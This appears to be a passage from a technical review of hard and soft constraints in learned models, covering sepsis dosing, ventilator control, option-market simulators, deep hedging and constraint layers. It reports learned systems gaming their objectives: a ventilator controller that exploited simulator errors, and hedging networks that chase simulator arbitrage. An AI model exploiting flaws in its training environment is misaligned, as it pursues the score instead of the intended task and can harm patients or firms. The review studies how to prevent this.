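Jeter and colleagues were especially concerned about giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Their reproduction cannot show whether the program's doses were dangerous, because it used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues defended low doses as a way to avoid excess fluid, but accepted that the program could have learned some wrong decisions and was not ready for clinical use.

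### Penalising dangerous doses

Some of the same researchers later looked for dangerous recommendations. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards, such as giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. In 984,269 recorded situations, doctors made hazardous choices 21,489 times and the program 20,079 times. Retraining the program with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice reduced its count to 18,929.

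The penalty is a soft constraint, and most of the hazardous choices remained. A check on each patient's measurements could block all of them, but Festor and colleagues had reason to doubt their own definitions of a hazardous choice. Doctors have no agreed threshold for low or high blood pressure, and a patient with a brain injury may need a pressure that would be too high for someone else. Doctors left very low pressure untreated in 53.7% of the cases that met the definition. Some of those decisions were probably mistakes, but others may have been sensible for patients who were otherwise fairly well.

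The same study estimated the original program's value at 99.5 and the doctors' at 0. If it used the 2018 scale, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survives, which for a disease this deadly would suggest a fault in the evaluation more than an effective treatment.

### What recent trials add

The program generally advised giving more patients a low dose of vasopressor and giving less fluid. Randomised trials have since tested a related strategy, in which doctors start vasopressors before they have finished giving fluids. The 2026 review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* concludes that this is safe, reduces early fluid use and gets patients to the blood-pressure target sooner. But it did not improve survival in two sufficiently large randomised trials. The review attributes the conflicting results of observational studies mainly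 to differences in how sick the patients were and how the studies defined early treatment.

These trials do not refute the AI Clinician, because they applied one rule to everyone, whereas the AI Clinician recommends different doses for different patient states. But they show that a treatment can improve blood pressure without saving lives, and they make the large survival gains estimated from old records harder to believe.

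Other dosing questions remain open. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial comparing two thresholds for adding a second vasopressor, 0.1 and 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* that randomised trials have not clearly favoured any one drug as the second vasopressor.

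Newer learning methods are less likely to recommend rare treatments. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, chose steroid doses with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of treatments that the data do not support well. They checked the result on a second database, but their study is also retrospective, and lowering the estimated value of rare doses does not correct for doctors giving common doses to sicker patients.

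### A ventilator trained on an artificial lung

Engineers can run experiments to fill gaps in the data if no patient is involved. In *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control*, Suo, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) did this with a ventilator connected to an artificial lung. A ventilator has to follow a pressure curve a clinician sets for each breath. Standard controllers often overshoot the curve or oscillate around it, and high pressure combined with high volume can injure the lungs.

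Suo and colleagues first learned a simulator that predicts the next airway pressure from recent pressures and valve commands. They collected training data by adding random disturbances to the commands of a controller known to be safe. Some of the largest disturbances came at the start of a breath, when the lung is at rest and experiments are safer. The data therefore covered a wide range of commands but only a limited range of pressures, and they tested the simulator only in conditions relevant to the task. Over whole simulated breaths, its average error was between 0.39 and 0.85 centimetres of water for the six lung settings, on pressure curves that peaked at 10 to 35 centimetres.

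They then trained a neural network inside the simulator to correct a standard controller's commands, and limited the size of the correction. On the real equipment, this worked much better than using the controller that scored best in the simulator, which had probably learned to exploit the simulator's errors. In all six settings, the corrected controllers followed the curves on the physical test lung more closely than the best standard controller did. A single network trained on several settings also beat the best single standard controller.

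The pressure limit was separate from the learned model. Software stopped the run if the measured pressure or volume went too high, if a tube came loose or if the software itself responded too slowly. A mechanical valve served as a backup. Both pressure and volume need limits because lungs differ in stiffness. A pressure rise of 20 centimetres of water adds 200 millilitres of air to the stiffest lung in the study and 1,000 millilitres to the most flexible.

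Stopping is a safe response on a test bench, but a sedated patient must keep receiving breaths, so a clinical version would have to switch to a backup controller. Suo and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They did not test it on patients, and their artificial lung does not cough, get worse or try to breathe on its own.

### Which medical constraints can be hard?

| Constraint | How certain it is | Suitable form |
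|---|---|---|
| The amount of a drug in the body is not negative | Certain | Hard, in the model |
| An answer lies within the survey's range | True by definition | Hard, in the model |
| What enters the body stays, leaves or changes into something else | Certain, but records miss some of it | Hard, with a term for unrecorded losses |
| A dose stays below an absolute maximum | Chosen by experts | Hard, on the action |
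| Fluid raises blood pressure | Usual | Soft |
| Mean arterial pressure stays above 65 | A common target | Soft, adjusted to the patient |

Even the range of allowed forecasts needs checking. Some of the student questionnaires have scores up to 16 or 20, but Lu and colleagues changed every score above 10 to 10, which affected 1.5% of the scores for negative feelings. Their range is correct for the altered data, but a model limited to it cannot forecast a real score of 14.

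Even a model that obeys mass balance can be wrong if the patient's records are incomplete. If a patient receives 3 litres of fluid and passes 1 litre of urine, her charted balance is 2 litres. If she has also lost 0.8 litres through her skin and breath, only 1.2 litres remain, and a model that must match the chart would overestimate the fluid in her body. Suo and colleagues give a simple lung equation in which the volume changes only by the air that the ventilator supplies. If a tube leaked, this equation would similarly overestimate the volume.

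A dose ceiling can be absolute even though its value is a matter of judgement, because it limits what a machine may do. It should be high enough for the sickest patient who might need the drug. Lower ceilings that apply only under certain conditions are harder to justify. Festor and colleagues counted the highest vasopressor dose as hazardous when mean arterial pressure was above 95 mmHg, but a patient with a brain injury may need that pressure. An alert that a doctor can override would suit this case better than an absolute block.

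Blood-pressure targets are even less certain. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) gives 65 as the traditional minimum but adds that a single target for all sepsis patients no longer seems appropriate.

Constraints that sound obvious may be the most dangerous to get wrong. Lu and colleagues suggest that researchers who believe an intolerable inner state drives suicidal thoughts could require a model to keep the level of those thoughts below that of distress. They present this as a theory to test. As a hard constraint in a warning system, it would prevent the model from representing a patient whose suicidal thoughts are at 8 while her distress is at 5, even though a calm patient with strong suicidal thoughts may be the one who most needs help.

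## Market models whose prices allow riskless profit

Some sets of option prices are wrong whatever the stock does next, because they allow arbitrage, a trade that may make a profit and cannot make a loss. A learned market model can produce such a set even when it predicts each price to within a few per cent.

Banks and trading firms use market models mainly to simulate thousands of possible price sequences, since history provides only one. A firm can use these simulations to estimate how much its portfolio might lose, to choose hedges, or to train a program to trade. Arbitrage in the simulated prices is most harmful in training, because the program can learn to collect a profit that the real market does not offer.

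### Option prices that contradict one another

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a fixed date, the maturity. If the share is worth S on that date and the strike is K, the option pays max(S − K, 0).

Assume for now that interest rates are zero, the share pays no dividends, and traders can buy and sell each option at the same price. For calls with the same maturity, the price cannot rise with the strike. A call with a strike of 90 always pays at least as much as one with a strike of 100. If it cost less, a trader could buy it, sell the other and keep the difference. The two payoffs also never differ by more than 10, so the two prices cannot differ by more than 10 either.

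The price must also be convex in the strike, meaning that each equal step up in strike lowers the price by no more than the step before. Suppose a model forecasts prices of 14, 10 and 5 at strikes of 90, 100 and 110. The prices fall with the strike, as they should, but by 4 and then by 5. A trader buys the 90 and 110 calls for 19, sells two of the 100 calls for 20, and has 1 left over today. At maturity the position pays:

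| Share price | 90 call | Two 100 calls sold | 110 call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 105 | 15 | −10 | 0 | 5 |
| 110 | 20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 130 | 40 | −60 | 20 | 0 |

The total is never negative, so the trader keeps the 1 and may receive up to 10 more. The middle price must be at most 9.5, the average of the outer two, to rule this out. If the true prices are 14, 9.5 and 5, an error of 0.5 in a single forecast creates the arbitrage.

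Such prices also imply a negative probability. If the share could finish only at multiples of 10, the position would pay 10 if the share finished at 100 and nothing otherwise. Its price should then be 10 times the probability of that outcome, so a price of −1 implies a probability of −10%.

The last condition is that, at the same strike, a call with a later maturity cannot cost less than an earlier one. Suppose a six-month call with a strike of 100 costs 5 and a three-month call costs 6. A trader buys the six-month call, sells the three-month call and keeps 1. If the share is below 100 after three months, the call she sold expires worthless. If it is above 100, the buyer exercises the call, so she borrows a share, hands it over and receives 100. Three months later she must return a share, and her own call ensures she can buy one for at most the 100 she received. She can fix the rule for the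 later trade in advance and needs no forecast.

This argument fails if the share pays dividends, because she would owe them to the share's lender, or if the interest rate is negative, because her 100 would shrink. Cohen and colleagues account for known interest rates and dividends by expressing each strike as a fraction of the forward price, the price agreed today for delivery at maturity.

### An options market reduced to two factors

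The neural SDE market model of Cohen and colleagues satisfies these conditions by construction. They trained it on a simulated year of prices for 46 options, in 10,000 steps. The prices came from a standard option model fitted to market quotes for dollar–Brazilian real currency options on 28 October 2008.

The model calculates each price from a few factors, as an average plus a fixed weight times each factor. In a small invented example with one factor ξ, the prices at strikes of 90, 100 and 110 are

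14 + ξ, 8 + 2ξ and 4 + ξ

Convexity requires the outer two prices to add up to at least twice the middle one:

(14 + ξ) + (4 + ξ) − 2(8 + 2ξ) = 2 − 2ξ ≥ 0

so ξ can be at most 1. The other conditions on these three prices require ξ to be at least −4. Every no-arbitrage condition is a linear inequality in the prices, and because the prices are linear in the factors, it is also a linear inequality in the factors. With two factors, each inequality allows one side of a straight line. For the 46 options, Cohen and colleagues found that seven lines were enough, so the safe set is a polygon with seven sides.

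Compressing prices into factors can itself create arbitrage. Cohen and colleagues chose the first factor to limit arbitrage from trading over time. When they chose the second to reproduce the prices as accurately as possible, the reconstructed prices contained static arbitrage at 28% of time points, although the original prices came from an arbitrage-free model. Choosing the second factor to avoid static arbitrage instead reduced this share to 0.37%, and the average price error also fell, from 5.1% to 3.9%. They removed the 37 time points that still contained arbitrage before training.

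Neural networks then learn how the factors move. To keep the factors inside the polygon, Cohen and colleagues use the boundary test for stochastic models, so that at each side the drift must not point outward and no random shock may cross. They alter the networks' outputs in two ways:

- They multiply the part of the diffusion that points towards a nearby side by √(ρ/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the distance to that side. The multiplier is 0.71 at a distance of 1, about 0.1 at a distance of 0.01, and zero on the side itself.
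- They set a maximum outward drift that shrinks to zero at the side. If the network's drift exceeds it, the model adds a pull towards a point inside the polygon, just strong enough to remove the excess.

Neither change has much effect far from the sides, so the network remains free to fit the data there.

To test whether arbitrage-free training data alone would keep the factors inside the polygon, Cohen and colleagues trained the same network on the same data without the two changes. Training converged faster, but in simulation the factors left the polygon and reached very unrealistic values. With the changes and the same random seed, they stayed inside for all 10,000 steps. The paper shows one long path from each version, so it does not measure how often an unconstrained model fails.

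Arbitrage-free prices were not always realistic. The learned model estimated the share's volatility with an average error of 5%, but an index of expected volatility calculated from its simulated option prices had far fewer extreme values than the same index in the original data. Adding eleven more factors largely corrected this. However, the altered drift and diffusion control only the first two factors, so the larger model needs a separate step that adjusts simulated prices whenever they contain arbitrage.

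### Hedging real options

In the follow-up paper, *Hedging option books using neural-SDE market models*, the same team moved to real data. They trained a two-factor model on daily prices of options on two European share indices, the EURO STOXX 50 and the DAX, from 2002 to 2018. They tested it on EURO STOXX 50 options over 700 trading days from January 2019 to September 2021.

The main test portfolio holds equal amounts of every traded call within the model's range of strikes and maturities. The hedging error is the typical change in the value of the hedged portfolio, as a percentage of the change without a hedge. The team compared their model with the Black–Scholes model, which assumes constant volatility, and the Heston model, in which volatility varies randomly. They tested two versions of their own hedge with an added option, one that uses only the factor weights and one that also uses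 the learned dynamics.

| Hedge | Black–Scholes | Heston | Factor weights only | With learned dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index only, adjusted daily | 20.19% | 19.77% | – | 18.44% |
| Index only, adjusted weekly | 33.48% | 33.33% | – | 30.35% |
| Index and one option, daily | 4.36% | 4.35% | 4.22% | 4.33% |
| Index and one option, weekly | 4.13% | 4.64% | 4.09% | 6.13% |

The learned dynamics helped when the index was the only hedge, especially from March to September 2020, after the pandemic reached the markets. Share prices and volatility tend to move in opposite directions, and the neural SDE captured this better than the Heston model did. When the hedge also included an option, the benefit of the learned dynamics depended on that option's maturity. The table's figures are for an option with about seven months left. With that option, the learned dynamics did not improve on the factor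 weights alone and made the weekly hedge worse. They reduced the error for options with less than seven months left when the hedge was adjusted daily, and less than five months left when it was adjusted weekly. The paper acknowledges that modelling the factors' dynamics may be unnecessary in some cases.

Results for other portfolios were mixed. When the hedge for a single option included another option, the Heston model had the lowest daily error, at 10.68%, compared with 11.06% for the learned dynamics. For calendar spreads, which combine two maturities, adding an option to the hedge with every method made the portfolio more variable than leaving it unhedged, with daily errors from 111% to 164%.

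The comparison does not include a neural SDE without the no-arbitrage constraints, so it cannot show whether the constraints improved the hedges. The hedging errors also exclude trading costs.

During the 2020 crash, the factors that best fitted the real prices fell outside the arbitrage-free polygon on five days, including 16 March. With only two factors, the model could not represent those days' prices accurately, so the team does not take the result as evidence of arbitrage in the market. The best-fitting factors had never left the polygon in the training data, even though those data included the 2008 financial crisis. A hard constraint can therefore exclude real market conditions if the model behind it is too simple, and filtering the training set as in the first paper would leave out those five days.

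### Arbitrage that the constraints leave open

The guarantee covers only the options on a fixed grid of strikes and maturities. Prices between the grid points come from interpolation, which must also preserve the no-arbitrage conditions. Cohen and colleagues exclude options that are very close to maturity or have strikes far from the current share price, because these seldom trade.

The constraints also allow arbitrage by trading over time, which no check on a single day's prices would find. For example, a simulator's option prices could pass every test each day while its share price always rises on the day after a fall. A trader who bought after each fall and sold a day later would never lose.

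Certain conditions linking the drift of each price to its random motion rule out such strategies. Cohen and colleagues could not fully impose these conditions because their grid is defined by time to maturity. A six-month option becomes a five-month option after a month, so each contract moves off its grid point as time passes. They chose factors that keep violations small.

They consider this kind of arbitrage less worrying because a trading partner would typically need to know the model to exploit it, whereas anyone can check today's prices against one another. This is reassuring for a bank that quotes prices to others, but a program trained inside the simulator can find profitable patterns by trial and error, without being told how the model works.

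### How a hedging program learns to chase profit

Deep hedging trains a neural network to choose hedging trades in a simulated market. Training rewards a high average gain over many simulated paths and penalises risk. Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deep Hedging* that if the simulator contains profitable trades, the network learns a mixture of a true hedge and a strategy for making money.

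A later paper by the same team, *Deep Hedging: Learning to Remove the Drift* (Buehler, Murray and colleagues, 2021), proves that no best strategy exists when there is true arbitrage and no trading costs or limits. One set of the option position above pays 1 today, and a million sets pay a million. The score keeps rising with the size of the trade, so training has no optimum to converge to. Position limits would stop the growth, but training would still push the network to trade up to them.

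Profit that is likely but not certain causes a less obvious problem. Buehler and colleagues give the example of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 2015 to 2021. A network trained on this period may learn that buying calls on the index is a winning strategy, because the index mostly rose. They worry that the network relies too much on the pattern's size and on its continuing, though they do not regard the pattern as a statistical mistake.

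An invented example shows how far this can distort a hedge. A bank has sold a contract that loses 1 for every 1 the share rises, so holding one share is a perfect hedge. In the simulator, the share rises by 0.5 a month on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The network's score is the average gain minus 0.005 times the variance. If it holds a shares beyond the one it needs, the score is

0.5a − 0.125a²

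which is highest at a = 2. The network therefore holds three shares instead of one, and the extra two have nothing to do with the contract. If the share's real average change is zero, they earn nothing on average and expose the bank to monthly swings of about 10, where the plain hedge has none. Ten years of data could not settle which average is right. The standard error over 120 months is 5/√120, or about 0.46, almost as large as the estimated rise.

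Buehler and colleagues remove the drift by reweighting the simulated paths. They first train a network to maximize risk-adjusted profit, starting with no portfolio. They then reduce the weight of paths on which this strategy gains and increase the weight of paths on which it loses. Suppose a share rises by 10 on 60% of paths and falls by 10 on the rest, for an average gain of 2. Their exponential formula multiplies the weight of each rising path by 0.83 and of each falling path by 1.25. Rises and falls then have equal total weight, so the average gain is zero, and a hedging network trained on the reweighted paths cannot profit from the drift.

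When trading costs money, the method leaves some drift, but never more than the cost of trading on it. Buehler and colleagues apply it to two option-market simulators, a simple statistical model and a neural network, and say the resulting hedges are robust to errors in the estimated drift.

Reweighting a simulator's paths cannot remove static arbitrage. If a trade gains on some paths and loses on none, its average gain is positive whenever every path has a positive weight. The simulated prices must therefore satisfy the static no-arbitrage conditions across strikes and maturities before reweighting can remove their drift.

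Some of the drift that the method removes may be real. Sellers of put options, which pay out when prices fall, earn a profit on average because they insure others against crashes. The reweighted paths suit a hedging program, but they would mislead a firm that wants to know how likely a loss is, because the weights no longer reflect how often each path occurs.

### Real quotes also violate the conditions

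Recorded option prices also contain arbitrage, but usually nobody could have collected the profit. This weakens the argument that a realistic simulator should reproduce the arbitrage.

Markets quote a higher price to buyers than to sellers, but data sets often record only the midpoint. Suppose the prices of 14, 10 and 5 are midpoints, and a trader pays 0.3 more than the midpoint to buy and receives 0.3 less to sell. The two outer calls then cost 19.6, and selling the two middle calls brings in 19.4. The trader pays 0.2 for the position instead of receiving 1, so it can lose money.

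Stale prices have a similar effect. If the 100 call last traded in the morning, when the share was worth more, its recorded price may be too high relative to the afternoon prices of the other two. No trader could have traded at all three prices at once, but a simulator trained on these records may offer them together.

One remedy is to repair the data before training. In *Detecting and repairing arbitrage in traded option prices* (2020), Cohen and colleagues express the no-arbitrage conditions for any collection of strikes and maturities as a compact set of linear inequalities, so violations are quick to find. Their method then adjusts the prices until all the inequalities hold. In the example, lowering the middle price by 0.5 is enough, whereas adjusting either outer price alone would take a change of 1. Cohen and colleagues also applied the method to the simulated prices from their larger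 model, where it had little effect on the distributions of most factors.

The smallest repair that removes the arbitrage can make a correct price wrong. Lowering the middle price does this if the stale quote was the 5 and the true price was 6. Where the data include both buying and selling prices, a simulator can instead keep them and charge the difference on every trade. The midpoints stay unrepaired, but the false profit disappears if the violation is smaller than the cost of exploiting it.

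### Penalties and built-in guarantees

A designer can also penalise arbitrage during training, which discourages it but does not strictly prevent it. Buehler and colleagues cite a simulator trained this way by Bergeron and colleagues, who reported no problems when they used it to analyse scenarios.

Buehler and colleagues prefer to generate "discrete local volatilities", a grid of numbers from which they calculate the option prices. If none of these numbers is negative, the prices contain no static arbitrage. This replaces the many conditions on prices with a single condition that a network can satisfy easily, for example by squaring its outputs. The more familiar implied volatilities, which are the volatilities at which the Black–Scholes formula gives the options' prices, can allow static arbitrage even when none of them is negative.

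In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) compared penalties with other methods on a small test problem. They trained a network on 100 noisy points to learn a curve that never falls, though some of the points came from a section that slopes slightly downward. They repeated the training 100 times with each method and checked the curve's slope at 10,000 points.

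| Method | Runs with no violation | Average training error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 0.078 |
| Penalty | 2 | 0.092 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variables | 100 | 0.096 |
| Constraint built into the network | 100 | 0.085 |

They say the penalty performed poorly because it acts only where the curve is falling. Once the slope is positive, the penalty disappears, and later training steps can make the slope negative again.

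The proposed method, neural slack variables, adds a second network whose outputs are always positive. Training pulls the slope of the curve towards these outputs. The two never match exactly, so the pull continues after the violations have gone. This is still a soft constraint. The 100 runs had no violations at the points checked, but nothing proves that there are none between those points. The network with the constraint built in also had no violations and was more accurate, but such networks exist for only a few simple conditions.

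Wiedemann and colleagues also trained a model that generates implied volatility surfaces, which give implied volatility across strikes and maturities. They describe the model as robustly arbitrage-free. Even if each surface is free of arbitrage, a trader may still be able to make a riskless profit as one surface changes to the next.

With the penalty, violations in the small test were tiny, affecting 0.6% of the points on average, and the steepest downward slope averaged 0.0003. Wiedemann and colleagues consider even slight arbitrage a serious problem for the pricing and risk models that use a surface. A hedging network is unlikely to gain from exploiting violations this small if the simulator charges a realistic cost for every trade, but if trading is free, the network can multiply a tiny profit by taking an enormous position.

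### Coherent prices can still lead to large losses

The no-arbitrage conditions make prices consistent with one another but do not limit what a trader can lose. A bank that sells a call with a strike of 100 for 9, a price that meets those conditions, loses 91 if the share is at 200 when the call expires.

A model whose prices rule out riskless profit can still misestimate risk. Black–Scholes prices rule it out at any constant volatility, however unrealistic. At a volatility of 20% a year, a typical daily move is about 1.3%. On 12 March 2020 the EURO STOXX 50 fell by 12%, more than nine times as much, which is practically impossible under the model. A firm that relied on the model to set its reserves would have held far too little money, even though its prices were coherent. It would need limits on its positions and losses that do not depend on the model being right.

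## Building a constraint into the model

To make a violation impossible, a designer has to build the network so that no setting of its weights can break the rule. The main methods limit the range of each output, move each prediction to a permitted point, write the law into the form of the equation, or correct the weights while the model runs. These methods differ considerably in which rules they can handle and how much computation they need.

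### Limits taken from a reference model

Sridhar and colleagues enforce conformance by using the outputs of a trusted reference model to limit a network's. They take the recorded inputs and add others that need no measured outcome, such as parked cars with no throttle. An algorithm picks representative points among these inputs, and every other input belongs to the cell of its nearest point. In each cell they run the reference model on sampled inputs and note its lowest and highest outputs, Lo and Up. The network's prediction in that cell is then

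Lo + σ(f)(Up − Lo)

where f is the network's raw output and σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the reference model's outputs in a cell run from 110 to 118. If f is 2, then σ(2) is 0.88 and the prediction is 117. However large f becomes, the prediction never exceeds 118.

The reference model's output can't vary within a cell by more than the model's Lipschitz constant times the cell's width. The network's prediction therefore can't differ from the reference model's by more than that amount, so smaller cells give a tighter guarantee.

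If the reference model is a black box, designers can only estimate its range in each cell by sampling. Samples can miss the extremes, so the estimated range may be too narrow for the network to reproduce all of the reference model's predictions. Designers also can't calculate the guaranteed tolerance unless they know the black box's Lipschitz constant.

Sridhar and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems and measured how far the predictions strayed from the reference model.

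| System | Reference model | Violations compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Car on varied terrain | Simple equations under which a car at rest stays at rest | Average about 10,000 times lower, maximum about 1,000 times lower |
| Six drones, with drag and disturbed air | Standard equations for a four-rotor drone | Up to a million times lower |
| One patient with type 1 diabetes | Linear model in which insulin always lowers glucose | About ten times lower |

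Errors on the recorded data were similar to or slightly higher than those from ordinary training. The constrained car model learned in fewer than 300 training steps, compared with 12,000 for the augmented Lagrangian method.

For the patient, more insulin should never raise the predicted glucose, so the researchers also increased the insulin in each test input by a random amount between 0.6 and 1.0 and recorded how far the prediction rose. The paper gives no unit for the results.

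| Model | Largest rise | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.84 | 1.315 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 3.81 | 1.245 |
| Constrained, 1,000 cells | 0.92 | 0.0092 |
| Constrained, 1,500 cells | 0.20 | 0.0027 |
| Constrained, 2,000 cells | 0.18 | 0.0026 |

With 2,000 cells, the average rise was about 500 times smaller than for the ordinary network, but the largest rise, which matters more for safety, was only about 22 times smaller. Small violations remain because the method limits the prediction to a range, and the network can predict any value within it. More insulin can still raise the prediction within a cell, or move the input into a neighbouring cell with a higher range. For the same reason, if a cell holds both parked cars and cars moving at 0.1 metres per second, the model may predict that a parked car moves.

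Smaller cells would help, but the patient model has 30 inputs, and splitting each input's range in half would create about a billion cells. Two thousand cells can work only because they cluster where most inputs fall, so the tolerance is probably loose for unusual patient states.

### Projection to the nearest permitted point

A projection layer lets the network predict anything and then moves the result to the nearest permitted point. For a single linear rule a·y ≤ b, where y is the list of outputs, the nearest point has a formula:

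corrected y = y − a · max(0, a·y − b)/‖a‖²

Suppose a market model forecasts a price of 3 for a call with a strike of 90 and 5 for a call with a strike of 100. The price of a call cannot rise with the strike, so the second price must not exceed the first, which gives a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. The violation a·y and ‖a‖² are both 2, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1), and both corrected prices are 4.

Such a correction can make a correct forecast wrong. If the true prices are 5.5 and 5, the second forecast was perfect and is now off by 1. But the overall distance of the two forecasts from the truth has fallen from 2.5 to 1.8. If the rules are linear and the truth obeys them, moving to the nearest permitted point cannot increase this distance.

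When a prediction must satisfy several rules at once, finding the nearest point that does so usually requires solving an optimisation problem for every prediction. *HardNet* avoids this with a layer that applies a single formula, whose result satisfies all the rules but may not be the nearest point. The rules can change with the input. For example, a car's range of possible accelerations can depend on its speed. The paper also proves that a large enough network with this layer can still approximate any continuous function that satisfies the rules.

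The formula has two conditions. Some output must satisfy all the rules at every input, and no rule's coefficients may be a combination of the others'. Option prices break the second condition with only three strikes. For calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110, let d₁ be the drop in price over the first step and d₂ the drop over the second. The no-arbitrage rules require

0 ≤ d₂ ≤ d₁ ≤ 10

which puts three separate inequalities on two numbers. A designer would have to go back to solving an optimisation for each forecast.

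*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) applies a variant of this layer to observers, which estimate a system's full state from partial measurements. The layer guarantees that estimates from different starting points converge under the learned model. Proving that the estimates also approach the true state requires a further assumption about how accurate the learned model is.

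### Projection during a rollout

Conserved quantities need a correction at every step, because small errors add up. A frictionless weight on a spring shows the problem. In suitable units its position x and velocity v follow

dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x

and x² + v², which is twice its energy, stays constant. Start at x = 1 and v = 0 and take one Euler step of 0.1. The result is (1, −0.1), for which x² + v² is 1.01. The solver has added 1% to the energy even though the equations are exact, and after 100 such steps the energy is 2.7 times what it should be. The permitted states form a circle of radius 1, and the nearest point on it is (0.995, −0.0995). The exact solution is (0.995, −0.0998).

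Pal, Edelman and Rackauckas (2025), in *Semi-Explicit Neural DAEs*, build into a neural ODE any known equation g(x) = 0 that the state must satisfy. After each step, the program solves a small set of equations to find the nearest state where g is zero. A faster version calculates the slope of g only once per step, but it does poorly in some cases, and for those they recommend the full calculation.

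The tests covered six simulated systems, including a robot arm and two bodies in orbit, on rollouts much longer than those in training. With projection, the average constraint violation was below 10⁻¹⁰. Penalties reduced violations on some systems but made others unstable, and on a two-dimensional spring they produced trajectories that diverged. Another alternative, stabilisation, adds a constant pull towards the permitted states, but a strong pull makes the equations slow to solve and a weak one lets the state drift. For the same prediction error, projection was often faster than stabilisation and sometimes about as fast as having no constraint.

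*Projected Neural Differential Equations for Learning Constrained Dynamics* (2024) instead corrects the rate of change, removing any part that points away from the permitted states. The paper reports that the constraint then holds to machine precision, with a moderate increase in training time. That precision also requires an accurate solver. In the spring example, the rate of change at the starting point is already tangent to the circle, but the Euler step still leaves the circle.

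A predicted state can stay on the circle, and so have exactly the right energy, but still be in the wrong place. If a learned model of the spring runs 1% too fast, after 50 oscillations it is half an oscillation ahead and predicts the weight at the opposite end of its path.

The computer may also run out of time before an iterative projection finishes. Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, start from the centre of the permitted ellipsoid and step towards the network's output without leaving the ellipsoid. They can stop after any number of steps and calculate how far the result could be from the exact projection. They used ten steps to correct the accelerations that a small network chose for a simulated drone. The network and the safety layer together take up about 36 kilobytes on a microcontroller.

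The flights also tested whether a designer should train the network with the layer in place or add the layer after training. In 108 flights through narrow mazes, no drone with the layer touched a wall.

| Training examples | Reached the goal, trained with the layer | Reached the goal, layer added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 102 |

Training with the layer helped a lot when data were scarce and hurt slightly otherwise. With an untrained network, the layer kept every drone off the walls, but none reached the goal. The proof covers only the drone's planned motion. In simulation, gusts pushed some drones out of the permitted region even though every command was within limits.

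### Equations that obey the law automatically

Kushner and colleagues tested a glucose network whose weights have fixed signs. These signs prevent extra insulin from raising the predicted glucose, so the network needs no correction. The guarantee is exact for all inputs, whereas the cells of Sridhar and colleagues left small violations. However, fixed signs can enforce only rules about whether an input raises or lowers the prediction.

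A similar trick works for mass balance. Suppose that a drug moves between a patient's blood and her tissue and none is lost. An ordinary network would predict two rates of change, which might not cancel. If it predicts only one number r, the rate of transfer, and the model sets

blood: −r and tissue: +r

then the total stays constant whatever the network outputs. For chemical reactions with many substances, a fixed matrix does the same job and ensures that no atoms appear or vanish.

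For conservation of energy, the network outputs a single number H, the energy at position q and momentum p, and the model calculates the motion from its slopes:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

A Hamiltonian network learns an energy function H of position q and momentum p, and sets dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q. The rate of change of H is then (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. The network therefore conserves the energy function it has learned, which may differ from the real one. If there is friction, a designer can add a term that can only remove energy.

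Each of these designs required its own research. *An Invariant Compiler for Neural ODEs in AI-Accelerated Scientific Simulation* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) collects nine of them in a catalogue and uses a large language model to apply them. The user supplies the equations and the rules to preserve, and the language model picks the matching design and writes the code for a neural ODE. The user then trains the neural ODE on data as usual, and it makes predictions without the language model.

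Yu and colleagues used simulated systems to compare the resulting models with unconstrained neural ODEs and with penalty methods. In the table, "error" is the mean squared prediction error over 200 test runs.

| System and rule | Measure | Unconstrained | Penalty | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxide reactions: atoms conserved | Error | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| | Violation | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
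| Five competing species: shares add up to 1 | Error | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| | Violation | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Spiral motion inside a cone | Error | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | Violation | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The compiled models had the lowest error on all three systems, and their advantage can grow with time. For a simulated oscillator that heats its surroundings, the unconstrained model's error beyond the training period was 33 times the compiled model's when predictions ran for twice that period, and about 240 times when they ran for ten times that period.

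The comparison is probably unfair to penalties, since every penalty in the table had a weight of 10. On the cone, the penalty model violated the rule less than any other model but predicted very badly, which suggests that the weight was far too high.

The proofs apply to the designs in the catalogue, but a language model can still make a mistake when it writes a design out as code. Yu and colleagues make the model's output repeatable, which would only repeat the mistake. The generated code does include checks that measure violations. The compiler does not yet handle contact between bodies, sudden switches or random motion, which excludes a robot's foot striking the floor and the neural SDEs used for option prices.

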